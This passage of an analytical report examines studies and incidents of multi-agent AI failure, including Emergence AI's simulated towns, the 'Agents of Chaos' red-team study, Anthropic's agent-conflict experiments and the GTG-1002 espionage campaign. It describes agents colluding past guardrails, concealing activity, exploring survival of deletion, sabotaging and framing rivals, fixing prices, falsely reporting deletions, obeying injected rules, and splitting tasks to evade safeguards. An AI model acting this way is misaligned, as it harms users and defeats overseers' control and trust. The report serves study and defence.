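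Four of the towns each ran on one developer's model and the fifth on a mixture. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that the town run on Grok 4.1 Fast lost all ten of its agents within four days amid extreme violence, and that the GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, but with little violence. It also reports that the Gemini 3 Flash town kept all ten despite conflict and destruction of property, and that the mixed town kept three. The company left the rules unenforced to see whether agents would obey them anyway, so reporting a crime at a police station had no effect.

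The second season, which Emergence AI released on 15 September, added attacks. The fullest account is Yang Chen's Chinese news report on loss of control in AI simulations, *AI模拟实验现失控行为*. Researchers ran seven identical worlds for 16 days, each with different agents, on models that included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They then staged unexpected events such as disinformation campaigns and phishing (deceptive messages used to obtain information or access). *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) counts eight simulations. The reason for the difference is unclear, but an eighth world may have mixed the models, as one had in May.

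The researchers reported that after the staged events, the agents gave in to social pressure, began to use language that human observers found hard to follow, and tried to hide what they were doing. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" an agent. When they believed that people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. Angelo writes that agents can "easily" team up to get around safety restrictions. Yang Chen does not give the number of agents or incidents, which would help readers judge how easily this happens, and does not report that the phishing led agents to give away data.

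The "killing" was less alarming than it sounds if the second season kept the first season's rules, because the agents were then using a voting procedure that the designers had given them. For computer security, it matters more that they acted on a false report from their peers. Office agents that trusted one another in this way could lock out an innocent user or approve a payment because one of them had believed a phishing message.

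Most of the headlines were about the agents' strange language. The body of Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) describes it more modestly, as shared slang and new conventions that agents from DeepSeek, Anthropic and other developers adopted without instruction. People who work together also develop jargon, usually to save time. Slang becomes evidence of collusion if agents use it to pass on something they want to hide from their overseers. Emergence AI reports both odd language and attempts at concealment, but the press accounts do not establish that the agents used the language to conceal anything. Researchers can test for this by giving agents a secret to pass and a monitor to avoid.

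### What a simulation can establish

One well-documented simulation run is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible. Irregular's transcripts show that, with at least one set of models and instructions, a Reviewer agent does not reliably stop an Author agent from publishing a password. Emergence AI's results support weaker conclusions about what agents can do, because readers of the press accounts have to rely on the company's description of what happened.

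How often such incidents happen at work depends on how often agents meet the kind of obstacle that can lead to one, and how often they then go too far. If a company's agents met 1,000 refusals a day, going too far 0.1% of the time would produce about one incident a day, and 10% of the time about 100. A simulation with enough runs can estimate how often agents go too far with its own models, tools and instructions. It can't show how often agents meet such obstacles at work, because researchers decide where to put the obstacles in a simulation. Irregular's Analyst met a locked report, a vulnerable wiki and an error page that pointed to a list of known security flaws, all within one task.

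Chance also makes it hard to compare models. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from Emergence AI's published materials, because the original software is not public, and ran it 79 times with Grok agents. Results under identical rules varied so widely that the team advises researchers to repeat every condition several times. Emergence AI's first season had only one town per model, and Yang Chen's description suggests that the second did too, so violence in a town may be due to the model or to chance.

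In one of the four studies by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, a single agent committed between 86% and 100% of the crimes in a simulated town, and the researchers acknowledge that its prompt had steered it toward crime. A reader who saw only the town's total number of crimes might have concluded that the agents had turned to crime together.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect that their environment is simulated, and a company called MegaCorp could easily seem made up to them. An agent might then take risks that it would avoid in a real office, as Mythos 5 did when it convinced itself that a real software maintainer was simulated. It might instead behave unusually well because it suspects a test. Irregular does not report checking the agents' reasoning for either effect.

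Irregular cites two earlier cases to argue that its findings apply to real systems. According to a Reddit post, a coding agent blocked by a password barrier in February 2026 found another way to get full control of the machine. According to an Anthropic document, a model took access tokens, including one it knew belonged to someone else. Because both cases involve single agents, they support the claim that real agents sometimes treat a security barrier as a problem to solve, but not the claim that agents in real offices persuade one another to do so.

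Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Irregular evaluates models for leading AI developers and is backed by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. It concludes that standard security products were not designed for this threat. According to Tech Monitor, Emergence AI sells autonomous agents and systems for coordinating them, and it concluded from its first season that agents need guardrails based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that software obeys its rules. *Emergence coverage*, the company's own list of press articles, includes 42 pieces on the second season and an October announcement of record results in formal reasoning and verified code.

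Such an interest gives a company a reason to publish its most dramatic runs, though it does not make the transcripts false. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also have an interest, since they helped design the rule-enforcing system they tested in their town. But they registered each study before its first main run, reported every run, and published their code and data.

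## Personal data leaks and outages in the "Agents of Chaos" study

While Irregular and Emergence AI used invented companies and towns, a team based at Northeastern University gave agents real email accounts and invited other researchers to try to break the agents. Over about two weeks in February 2026, agents disclosed bank details, handed over other people's emails and disabled some of their own services. None of the documented leaks or outages required agents to collude. In most cases a single agent obeyed someone it should not have, and in two cases an agent passed a mistake on to others.

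### Six agents and twenty testers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers tested six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns an AI model into a personal assistant with memory and tools. The agents named Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

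Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, where it could run any command, install software and rewrite its own instructions. It handled email and used the chat platform Discord to talk to people and, in some cases, to other agents. According to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*, the machines were not connected to anyone's personal email or computer.

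Every agent had an owner, the person who had set it up and could change its permissions. But the team also told the agents to help any researcher who asked, which probably made them more willing to obey strangers. The team let untrusted people message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's developers advise against. On the project's home page, Shapira (2026) counts ten cases in which agents were vulnerable and six in which they behaved safely.

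### Disclosures of personal data

The most sensitive disclosure came from Jarvis, which managed the mailbox of a fictional graphic designer. The researchers had planted the designer's Social Security number (a US identity number), bank account number and medical details in his emails. A tester with no right to this information told Jarvis he needed help with an urgent project. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but then gave him the unredacted emails that contained it.

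Jarvis recognised the number as sensitive when the tester named it, but did not look for it in a longer text. Agents that summarise private material for one another can make the same error, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warned, but here it took only one agent and one persuasive person.

Jarvis's data was fictional, but some of what Ash disclosed was real. Ash gave a tester a list of 124 emails, with the senders' addresses and subject lines, and later the contents of nine. Most had nothing to do with the tester. The senders included members of the lab, so this was a leak of personal data, although only a colleague received it.

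Agents also revealed personal information that nobody had asked for. Doug grew suspicious of a request to arrange a meeting with its owner and refused it, but volunteered the owner's private email address. Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. Some of these agents were under pressure from a tester, but none had help from another agent.

### Services that agents disabled

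Natalie Shapira, the study's first author, asked the agent Ash not to tell its owner, Chris Wendler, about a made-up password she had emailed it. Ash agreed, but soon revealed on Discord that a secret existed. Shapira then pressed Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for this, so it eventually suggested resetting its email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. Shapira approved, then confirmed when Ash asked her to.

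The reset removed the mail software from Ash's machine, and Wendler had to reinstall it. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but Wendler could still read the email on the provider's website. A second agent had joined the conversation, but Ash came up with the reset and carried it out itself.

Some descriptions exaggerate this case. Northeastern University writes that Ash decided to reset "the entire email server", but the detailed account describes a local program and a tester who approved the plan twice. Ash was still at fault because it put an outsider's wishes above its owner's need for working email, then reported a deletion that had not happened.

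In another test, Shapira sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. Ten attachments totalled only about 100 megabytes, so the server probably reached a limit in the mail system rather than filling the agent's disk. Shapira had also asked Doug and Mira to save records of their conversations with her, and both did so without warning their owner. These growing records took up more storage, but large attachments can overload a mail server without any help from agents.

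The third interruption followed Ash's post about the researchers. One of them complained, then rejected every remedy Ash offered until Ash agreed to leave the chat server. Shapira and colleagues call this a self-imposed denial of service, which may be too strong, because Ash often replied when someone new addressed it, even though it announced over a dozen times that it was done responding. Its owner ended the episode by telling it to stay.

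### The long conversation between Ash and Flux

The study's best-known case of wasted resources was much shorter than first reported. The February preprint of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that two agents had talked to each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The revised report on the study's website states that they talked for about an hour on 8 February and then stopped by themselves.

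The later figure is more reliable, because the team built the website by having an AI coding agent check the paper against the original logs. The correction also removes the most worrying claim, that the agents kept going until their owner intervened. Even the preprint's token count, equivalent to roughly 45,000 words, was small for an agent and far less than the records of many OpenAI agents in July.

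A tester who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time, but gave them no stopping point. The agents also designed a system for coordinating with each other, which the tester had not requested. This case is the closest to collusion, because together they wasted their owner's computing resources on a conversation the owner had not ordered. But the team had put them in a shared channel and told them to help researchers, and nothing in the published account suggests that they were working against their owner.

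A single agent could also cause this kind of waste. When a tester asked Ash to keep checking a file, Ash started two programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. It could explain the problems this would cause on a larger scale, but left both programs running.

The team designed the relay experiment after an earlier false alarm. The agents' owner saw them replying to each other, feared an endless loop and took Flux offline, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. By contrast, OpenAI's staff had a real breach to contain when they took their package store offline in July.

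### Mistakes passed from one agent to another

Agents can spread harm without colluding if one of them accepts another's mistake. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error as spreading when one agent after another adopts it. One agent makes a false claim, a second reads it in their shared material and repeats it, and others may then adopt it from either of them. The whole group can come to accept the claim even if no agent meant to mislead the others.

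Collusion differs from this, but identifying it does not require proof of humanlike intentions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use words such as "colluding" to describe agents' behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents have such intentions.

Investigators can therefore tell whether an agent was colluding or only misled by looking at its behaviour, including how it responds when someone corrects the false claim. The correction removes a misled agent's reason for acting, but a colluding agent may continue, as OpenAI's agents did even though many had acknowledged that nobody had authorised the attack.

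In the study's clearest example of an agent passing along a mistake, a tester persuaded Ash to adopt rules for the chat server. The rules were in an online document that the tester could still edit, and he later added harmful instructions. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the tester reworded them after each refusal until Ash complied. At his direction, Ash removed people from the chat server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down.

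When other agents asked about the document, Ash explained it and shared the link with Jarvis, although neither the tester nor the document had told it to. Ash apparently believed the rules were legitimate when it shared them. Shapira and colleagues argue that this extended the attacker's control to a second agent. They do not report that Jarvis acted on the rules, so the case shows how a mistake can reach another agent, but not that sharing the rules caused further damage.

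Ash spread a different falsehood on 19 February, after the main test period. Shapira posed as its owner, invented an emergency that included false accusations against a named man, and asked Ash to warn as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them asked Shapira about the claim before acting on it. Agents that trusted Ash would not have made this check.

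### Agents that warned each other

In one case, contact between agents made one of them more cautious. Shapira had separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file; Doug refused and Mira complied. Later, their owner reminded both to deal with their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Shapira was using the same approach on both of them to learn about their systems. Mira agreed and said it would refuse such requests.

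The agents coordinated without being asked, but this served their owner's interests, so it was not collusion. Its effect may not have lasted. The researchers found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, which the agent relied on to carry lessons between sessions.

Mira also asked its owner how cautious it should be, whereas none of OpenAI's agents alerted a human in July. Unlike them, Mira could easily reach a human, because its owner used the same chat server. This fits the idea that agents are more likely to report a problem when they have someone to report it to. However, this is only one case, and Mira was not trying to pass an impossible test.

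Another case shows that agreement between agents can give false reassurance. A tester emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email and praised each other's judgement. But they had checked the claim by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. If the warning had been true, both agents would have trusted the impostor. The second agent's agreement would have added no protection because it relied on the same flawed check.

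### Finding the cause of a leak or outage

A leaked bank number looks the same whether one agent gave it away, an agent passed on a bad instruction, or two agents worked together to get it past a filter. Observers who see only the outcome can easily blame the wrong party. After Ash wrote online about the email reset, an agent outside the lab put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing a credential, although the person who had sent the password had asked Ash to delete it.

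The study shows that agents can leak data and interrupt services without colluding, but not how often they do so. The testers were trying to cause failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Ash was involved in half of the 16 cases, so the results depend heavily on one agent and the people who chose to test it. The software was also at an early stage, and the team had to help the agents with tasks as basic as setting up email.

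The study provides even less evidence about how often agents collude. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that let them act on their own. They also had no shared goal like the test that OpenAI's agents were trying to pass. Researchers looking for spontaneous collusion would need to give agents more freedom and a reason to cooperate.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* later provided the controlled comparisons that this study lacked. It rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents in closed test environments, each with a control version that removed only the hazard blamed for the harm. Agents running on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, compared with at most 1% without it.

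In one of these incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, even though the customer had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. In the rebuilt version, current models erased the live data in about half of the runs, but in none of the 15 control runs. Nobody had attacked Replit's agent, and 62 of the 72 incidents in the collection that caused real-world harm also happened without an attack.

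In most of the failures in the Northeastern study, a person deliberately misled or pressured an agent. The rebuilt incidents show that an agent can do serious damage even without such manipulation. They do not show what share of all agent failures happen without it, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

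## Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, August 2026

Agents can also disrupt a system by fighting over it, even without a secret plan or anyone misleading them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, copies of one model with ordinary programming jobs stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and released sabotage programs that copied themselves. Anthropic also tested whether agents that share their findings achieve more than agents working alone. Where a fair comparison was possible, both groups found about the same number of software flaws for the same amount of computation.

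### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Each run of the conflict experiment used three copies of the same Claude model, each with its own virtual machine. All three had to convert the same program, on a fourth machine, into another programming language, one into Go, one into Rust and one into TypeScript. Only one version could replace the original, so at least two of the agents could not finish the job as instructed. Anthropic did not tell the agents about each other. It ran the test 120 times with each model and watched each run for four hours.

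Anthropic says the agents started fighting quickly but does not give an average time. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that the fighting began within four hours of the agents noticing one another, but the whole run lasted four hours.

All the models assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, although the others were only following their own instructions. They sabotaged their rivals and protected their own work. They disabled accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped whatever a rival was running. They made some of the sabotage look like another agent's work, so an investigator could easily have blamed the wrong agent. Anthropic does not report that any of the sabotage spread beyond the test machines.

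Machine points out that nobody told the agents to attack. But Anthropic chose instructions that made a clash almost certain, and the agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. The experiment is good evidence of how these models behave once in conflict, but not of how often conflicts arise.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic counted a fight as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed to a resolution. About 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. Anthropic attributes this to the older models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

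The newer models could still do damage before their conflicts ended. Runs with Mythos 5, the earlier Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 mostly settled within two hours, but that is a long time for a public service to be unreliable. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

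Anthropic published no figures for how long the program itself was out of service. At least one agent, a Mythos Preview agent, saw a risk that endless fighting would make the live system unusable. It considered locking out the other two agents to prevent this, although it recognised that doing so might harm real colleagues.

In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their sabotage programs and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they settled the conflict themselves with a contest to see which version performed best. In one run, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

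This was a better outcome than sabotage, but no person had approved the contest, which left two of the three instructions not carried out. Agents that settle their conflicts this way are coordinating against some of their users' wishes, which is close to collusion.

### An accidental fight inside Anthropic

Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment. It does not identify the case, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in June, describes one that fits. Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, and a faulty setup sometimes started several of them in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many stopped the agents they were sharing with and tried to protect themselves from being stopped. Some wrongly blamed a safety filter for the stoppages.

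Sharing a workspace and a limited supply of requests was enough to bring these agents into conflict, even though their instructions were compatible. One agent can solve a maths problem without preventing another from doing so. Anthropic monitors most internal use of its models and found only this one case, so such fights seem to have been very rare. They may become more common as companies run more agents on the same systems.

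### Why measures against collusion would miss these outages

When these fights began, the agents were not exchanging secret messages or following a shared plan, the signs an operator worried only about collusion might look for. Each agent was pursuing the task its user had given it, and the harm came from the combination of those tasks. Hammond and colleagues had classed conflict as a separate type of failure for this reason, and Anderson cites Anthropic's experiment in warning against treating collusion as the only danger.

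Cutting off communication could even make this kind of failure worse. The agents reached many of their truces by leaving each other notes on the shared system. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or roughly one for every 20,000 requests.

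Like the flood, the outage of OpenAI's package store on 4 July resulted from heavy activity by agents. OpenAI's agents had a message board, so being able to communicate is not enough to prevent overload. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for using a shared system, but says its success depends on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

Similar agents are more likely to overload a system suddenly. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time on a programming project, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. This was harmless, but if agents all respond to a slow system by sending more requests, they can stop it working. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its models.

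Closing private channels may not stop collusion. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations seem to have adapted to one another in a similar way.

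Limiting what each agent can do would prevent some of the damage. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security recommends least privilege and human approval for sensitive actions. He notes that agents may make thousands of decisions before a security team notices anything unusual. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* also recommends least privilege, isolating agents from core systems, and regularly checking activity logs.

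Least privilege would probably have kept the agents in Anthropic's experiment from disabling accounts, because converting a program does not require that permission. It would not have removed the conflict, because each agent had a legitimate reason to replace the same program. Someone had to notice that the three instructions were incompatible and choose between them.

Conflict between users' agents also occurs outside programming and with models from companies other than Anthropic. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks with simulated users, such as placing a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests.

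The best remedy depended on the setting. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. Group orders succeeded more often when agents had to read their messages before ordering. The failures in these tests were much milder than sabotage, but they suggest that no single rule will prevent every conflict.

Anderson sees a similar difficulty in training, where teaching agents to work in teams may make them too ready to follow a group, and teaching them to resist manipulation may make them more aggressive. He cites Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training against hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training. A developer that responded to the Hugging Face breach by training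 agents to distrust their peers might therefore make them less likely to use message boards but more likely to fight each other.

### Coordinated and independent agents in a search for flaws

Groups of agents are more dangerous if contact with one another makes them more capable, as it seemed to in the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic tested part of this claim in its second main experiment. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned agents working independently to particular sections of the same projects' code.

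The table gives the results for Mythos Preview. Anthropic measured computation in tokens. The rates are calculated from its totals.

| | Independent agents | Coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | About 3 | About 10 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | About 3 | About 5 |

Anthropic considers the coordinated and independent agents comparable within the core code, where it had told the independent agents to look. The coordinated agents look three times as efficient overall, but they could search anywhere, and about half of their finds lay outside the core code. The remaining gap between three and five is not strong evidence of an advantage, since a single run produced only 21 finds and a few more or fewer would change the rate noticeably.

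The restriction to core code also leaves out the coordinated agents' ability to choose where to search, which may matter in an attack. These agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They may have found so many flaws outside the core code because they worked together, or because Anthropic let them look there. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need a third group with the same freedom to search but no forum.

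The totals also come from runs of very different lengths. The coordinated agents used four times as many tokens and kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. Independent agents with the same budget might have slowed down as they exhausted the easier flaws in their assigned sections. Both groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so the independent agents found nine that the coordinated agents missed in their much longer run.

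### Anderson's reply about real attacks

Anderson accepts that groups and individual agents found similar numbers of flaws with the same amount of computation, though he does not mention that this holds only for the core code. He argues that real attacks probably benefit more from parallel work and coordination than searches for flaws do. If a flaw lies in one piece of code, an agent that reads that piece can find it alone. But an attacker has to act before the defenders respond, and may need to combine several weaknesses.

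The point about speed is correct, but it also applies to independent agents. Forty-five agents that never communicate can still try 45 things at once. Communication makes them faster only if it helps them avoid repeating each other's work or switch sooner to an approach that has worked.

The case for combining findings is stronger. Anderson notes that current models rarely connect findings from different fields on their own, even when they have the knowledge and can follow the connection once someone points it out. One agent could therefore help another by telling it what kind of weakness to look for. Anthropic's test could not measure this benefit because it counted each flaw separately. Anderson does not measure it either, so his reply gives reason to doubt that Anthropic's result applies to real attacks but does not show how much more capable a group would be.

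Other results from Anthropic suggest that groups of agents can have difficulty combining information. In one test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that showed the other option was better. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

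Agents in larger groups can also disrupt each other's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. As the groups grew, a smaller share of their contributions made it into the finished code, and this share fell most steeply among the older models. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by rarely working on the same files. In an earlier Anthropic project, parallel agents did well on separate tasks, but when they all tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they fixed the same bug and overwrote each other's changes.

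These problems may hinder an attack less than a software project or a hiring decision. An agent that posts a working key does not have to persuade the others that it matters, because they can try it themselves. Several agents can also use the same key without interfering with one another's work, as they did in the breach of Hugging Face.

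## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which people directed the agents

Almost a year before Anthropic ran these experiments, hackers were using groups of its agents in real attacks. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how people chose the targets, assigned groups of Claude agents to them and approved the important steps. Because the hackers were the agents' operators, this coordination was sanctioned and does not count as collusion.

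### About 30 targets and a handful of breaches

The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that up to four succeeded and that the US government was not among the victims. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

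The agents took login credentials, system configurations and what Anthropic calls sensitive operational data. At one technology company they searched internal databases for proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic's example of a database theft also includes users' account details, which may well be personal data. But Anthropic does not name the victims or report how many records the agents stole, so outsiders can't tell how many people the thefts affected.

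Anthropic does not report any outages. Spies usually want a system to stay running so they can keep reading its data, and Anthropic found signs that the hackers had given other teams lasting access.

### How much of the work people did

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a summary published with the report, Anthropic says people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. They decided whether to move from studying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. If each of the 30 targets counted as a separate campaign, people would have made at most about 180 of these decisions.

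It is unclear what the 80–90% measures. Anthropic gives two worked examples. In one, a person spent 2–10 minutes reviewing 1–4 hours of the agents' work, and in the other, 5–20 minutes reviewing 2–6 hours. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter jobs, that is about two or three minutes per hour, and the agents' share of the time would be about 95%. But neither percentage includes building the system that ran the agents. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people had to do it. He thought the whole operation would have needed about ten people without the agents, and said it was "not fully automatic".

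People also had to check the results because Claude often exaggerated its findings, reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But by July 2026, OpenAI's agents had carried out such an attack, breaking into Hugging Face with nobody checking their work.

### How Anthropic found and stopped the campaign

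Splitting the work among agents hid its purpose from Anthropic's safeguards, but the sustained activity eventually alerted the company. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating, with Claude's help. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved the programs that flag suspicious requests and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

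The bans cut the hackers off from Claude but not from networks they had already entered. If other teams had lasting access, the victims still had to find and remove it themselves. Anthropic has not said whether they succeeded.

### Doubts about the evidence

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that defenders use to check their own systems for the same attacker. He added that existing tools could already detect the techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. This helped those organisations defend themselves, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's account of what had happened. Anthropic also had to correct its summary a day after publication. It had reported thousands of requests per second, and changed this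 to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had intervened.

Others doubted the account more broadly. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, did not believe that attackers could get a model to do things that nobody else could. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the report a "marketing stunt". According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being manipulated by people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve their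 own companies.

Anthropic has an interest in the subject, and its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence. That is a reason to want outside evidence, but it does not show that the account is wrong. The dispute over autonomy is narrower than it seemed, because Klein agreed that people had built and supervised the system. The US House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the phrase "partially autonomous", which fits his description.

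Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations and a choice of targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. These hours are weak evidence of nationality but better evidence that people were in charge, since agents running on their own don't need weekends off.

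Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be noticed. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposes all cyberattacks and accused the US of using the issue to smear China. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the group's connection with China as "likely", a more cautious attribution than Anthropic's.

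### What Anthropic added in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic researchers compared GTG-1002 with other attackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. They gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 and disclosed that it had compromised critical infrastructure and government targets in more than one country. They did not say what kind of infrastructure, or report that any of it had stopped working.

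GTG-1002 used 30 known techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom the researchers rated as medium risk. This supports Beaumont's point that the methods were ordinary. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out because of how it organised its agents to carry an attack from one stage to the next. But Anthropic devised the risk score and applied it to its own records, so the score is not independent confirmation.

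Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, regularly ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many others. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used Claude in attacks on several companies. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider.

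These thefts of personal data were far larger than anything investigators have found in the breach of Hugging Face. The attackers wanted data they could sell, use for extortion or pass to a government, while OpenAI's agents were looking for help with a test. Anthropic does not say how much of each theft coordinated agents carried out, so the comparison is better evidence of the attackers' aims than of the value of using a group.

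The September report also addressed an earlier criticism. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that it included indicators of compromise and that experts largely applauded it, although it gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Those indicators concern the newer cases, so they do not help outsiders check the account of GTG-1002.

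### How a directed attack differs from collusion

GTG-1002's operators chose an organisation, and the agents looked for a way in. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face themselves because they thought it might hold information about their test. Banks and ministries can expect spies to be interested in their data, but it is much harder for an organisation to foresee that agents will want something from it that might help them with a task it has never heard of.

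The operators of GTG-1002 could have stopped the attack by withholding their approval, but they wanted it to succeed, so a warning would only have revealed that someone had noticed. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone and had the power to stop them, but it did not know they were inside Hugging Face, so a warning could have ended that breach. When people direct an attack, others have to intervene. The model provider can close the attackers' accounts, and the victim can cancel stolen credentials.

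A provider loses that power if attackers run a model on their own computers. Saade said she would have built a private system in the hackers' place. Anderson warns that models anyone can download rely mainly on their training to refuse harmful requests and remain highly vulnerable to misuse.

Developers can reduce unplanned collusion by changing how they train agents, giving them tasks they can complete honestly, and closing channels they could use to find one another. These measures wouldn't stop people who set up the channel and choose the task themselves. To stop them, a provider needs to recognise malicious use across a group of agents, even when no single agent looks suspicious. Potential victims can use much the same defences against both kinds of collusion. Least privilege, for example, helps whether a spy told an agent to steal a key or the agent did so unprompted.

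Deliberate attacks may leave different traces, though. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco's security research group Talos, calls the OpenAI activity unintentional and "not a malicious intrusion". The agents improvised with public internet services, which left a trail that outsiders could follow. Attackers mostly use purpose-built infrastructure, which leaves less of a trail.

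### OpenAI's warning and the attacks that followed

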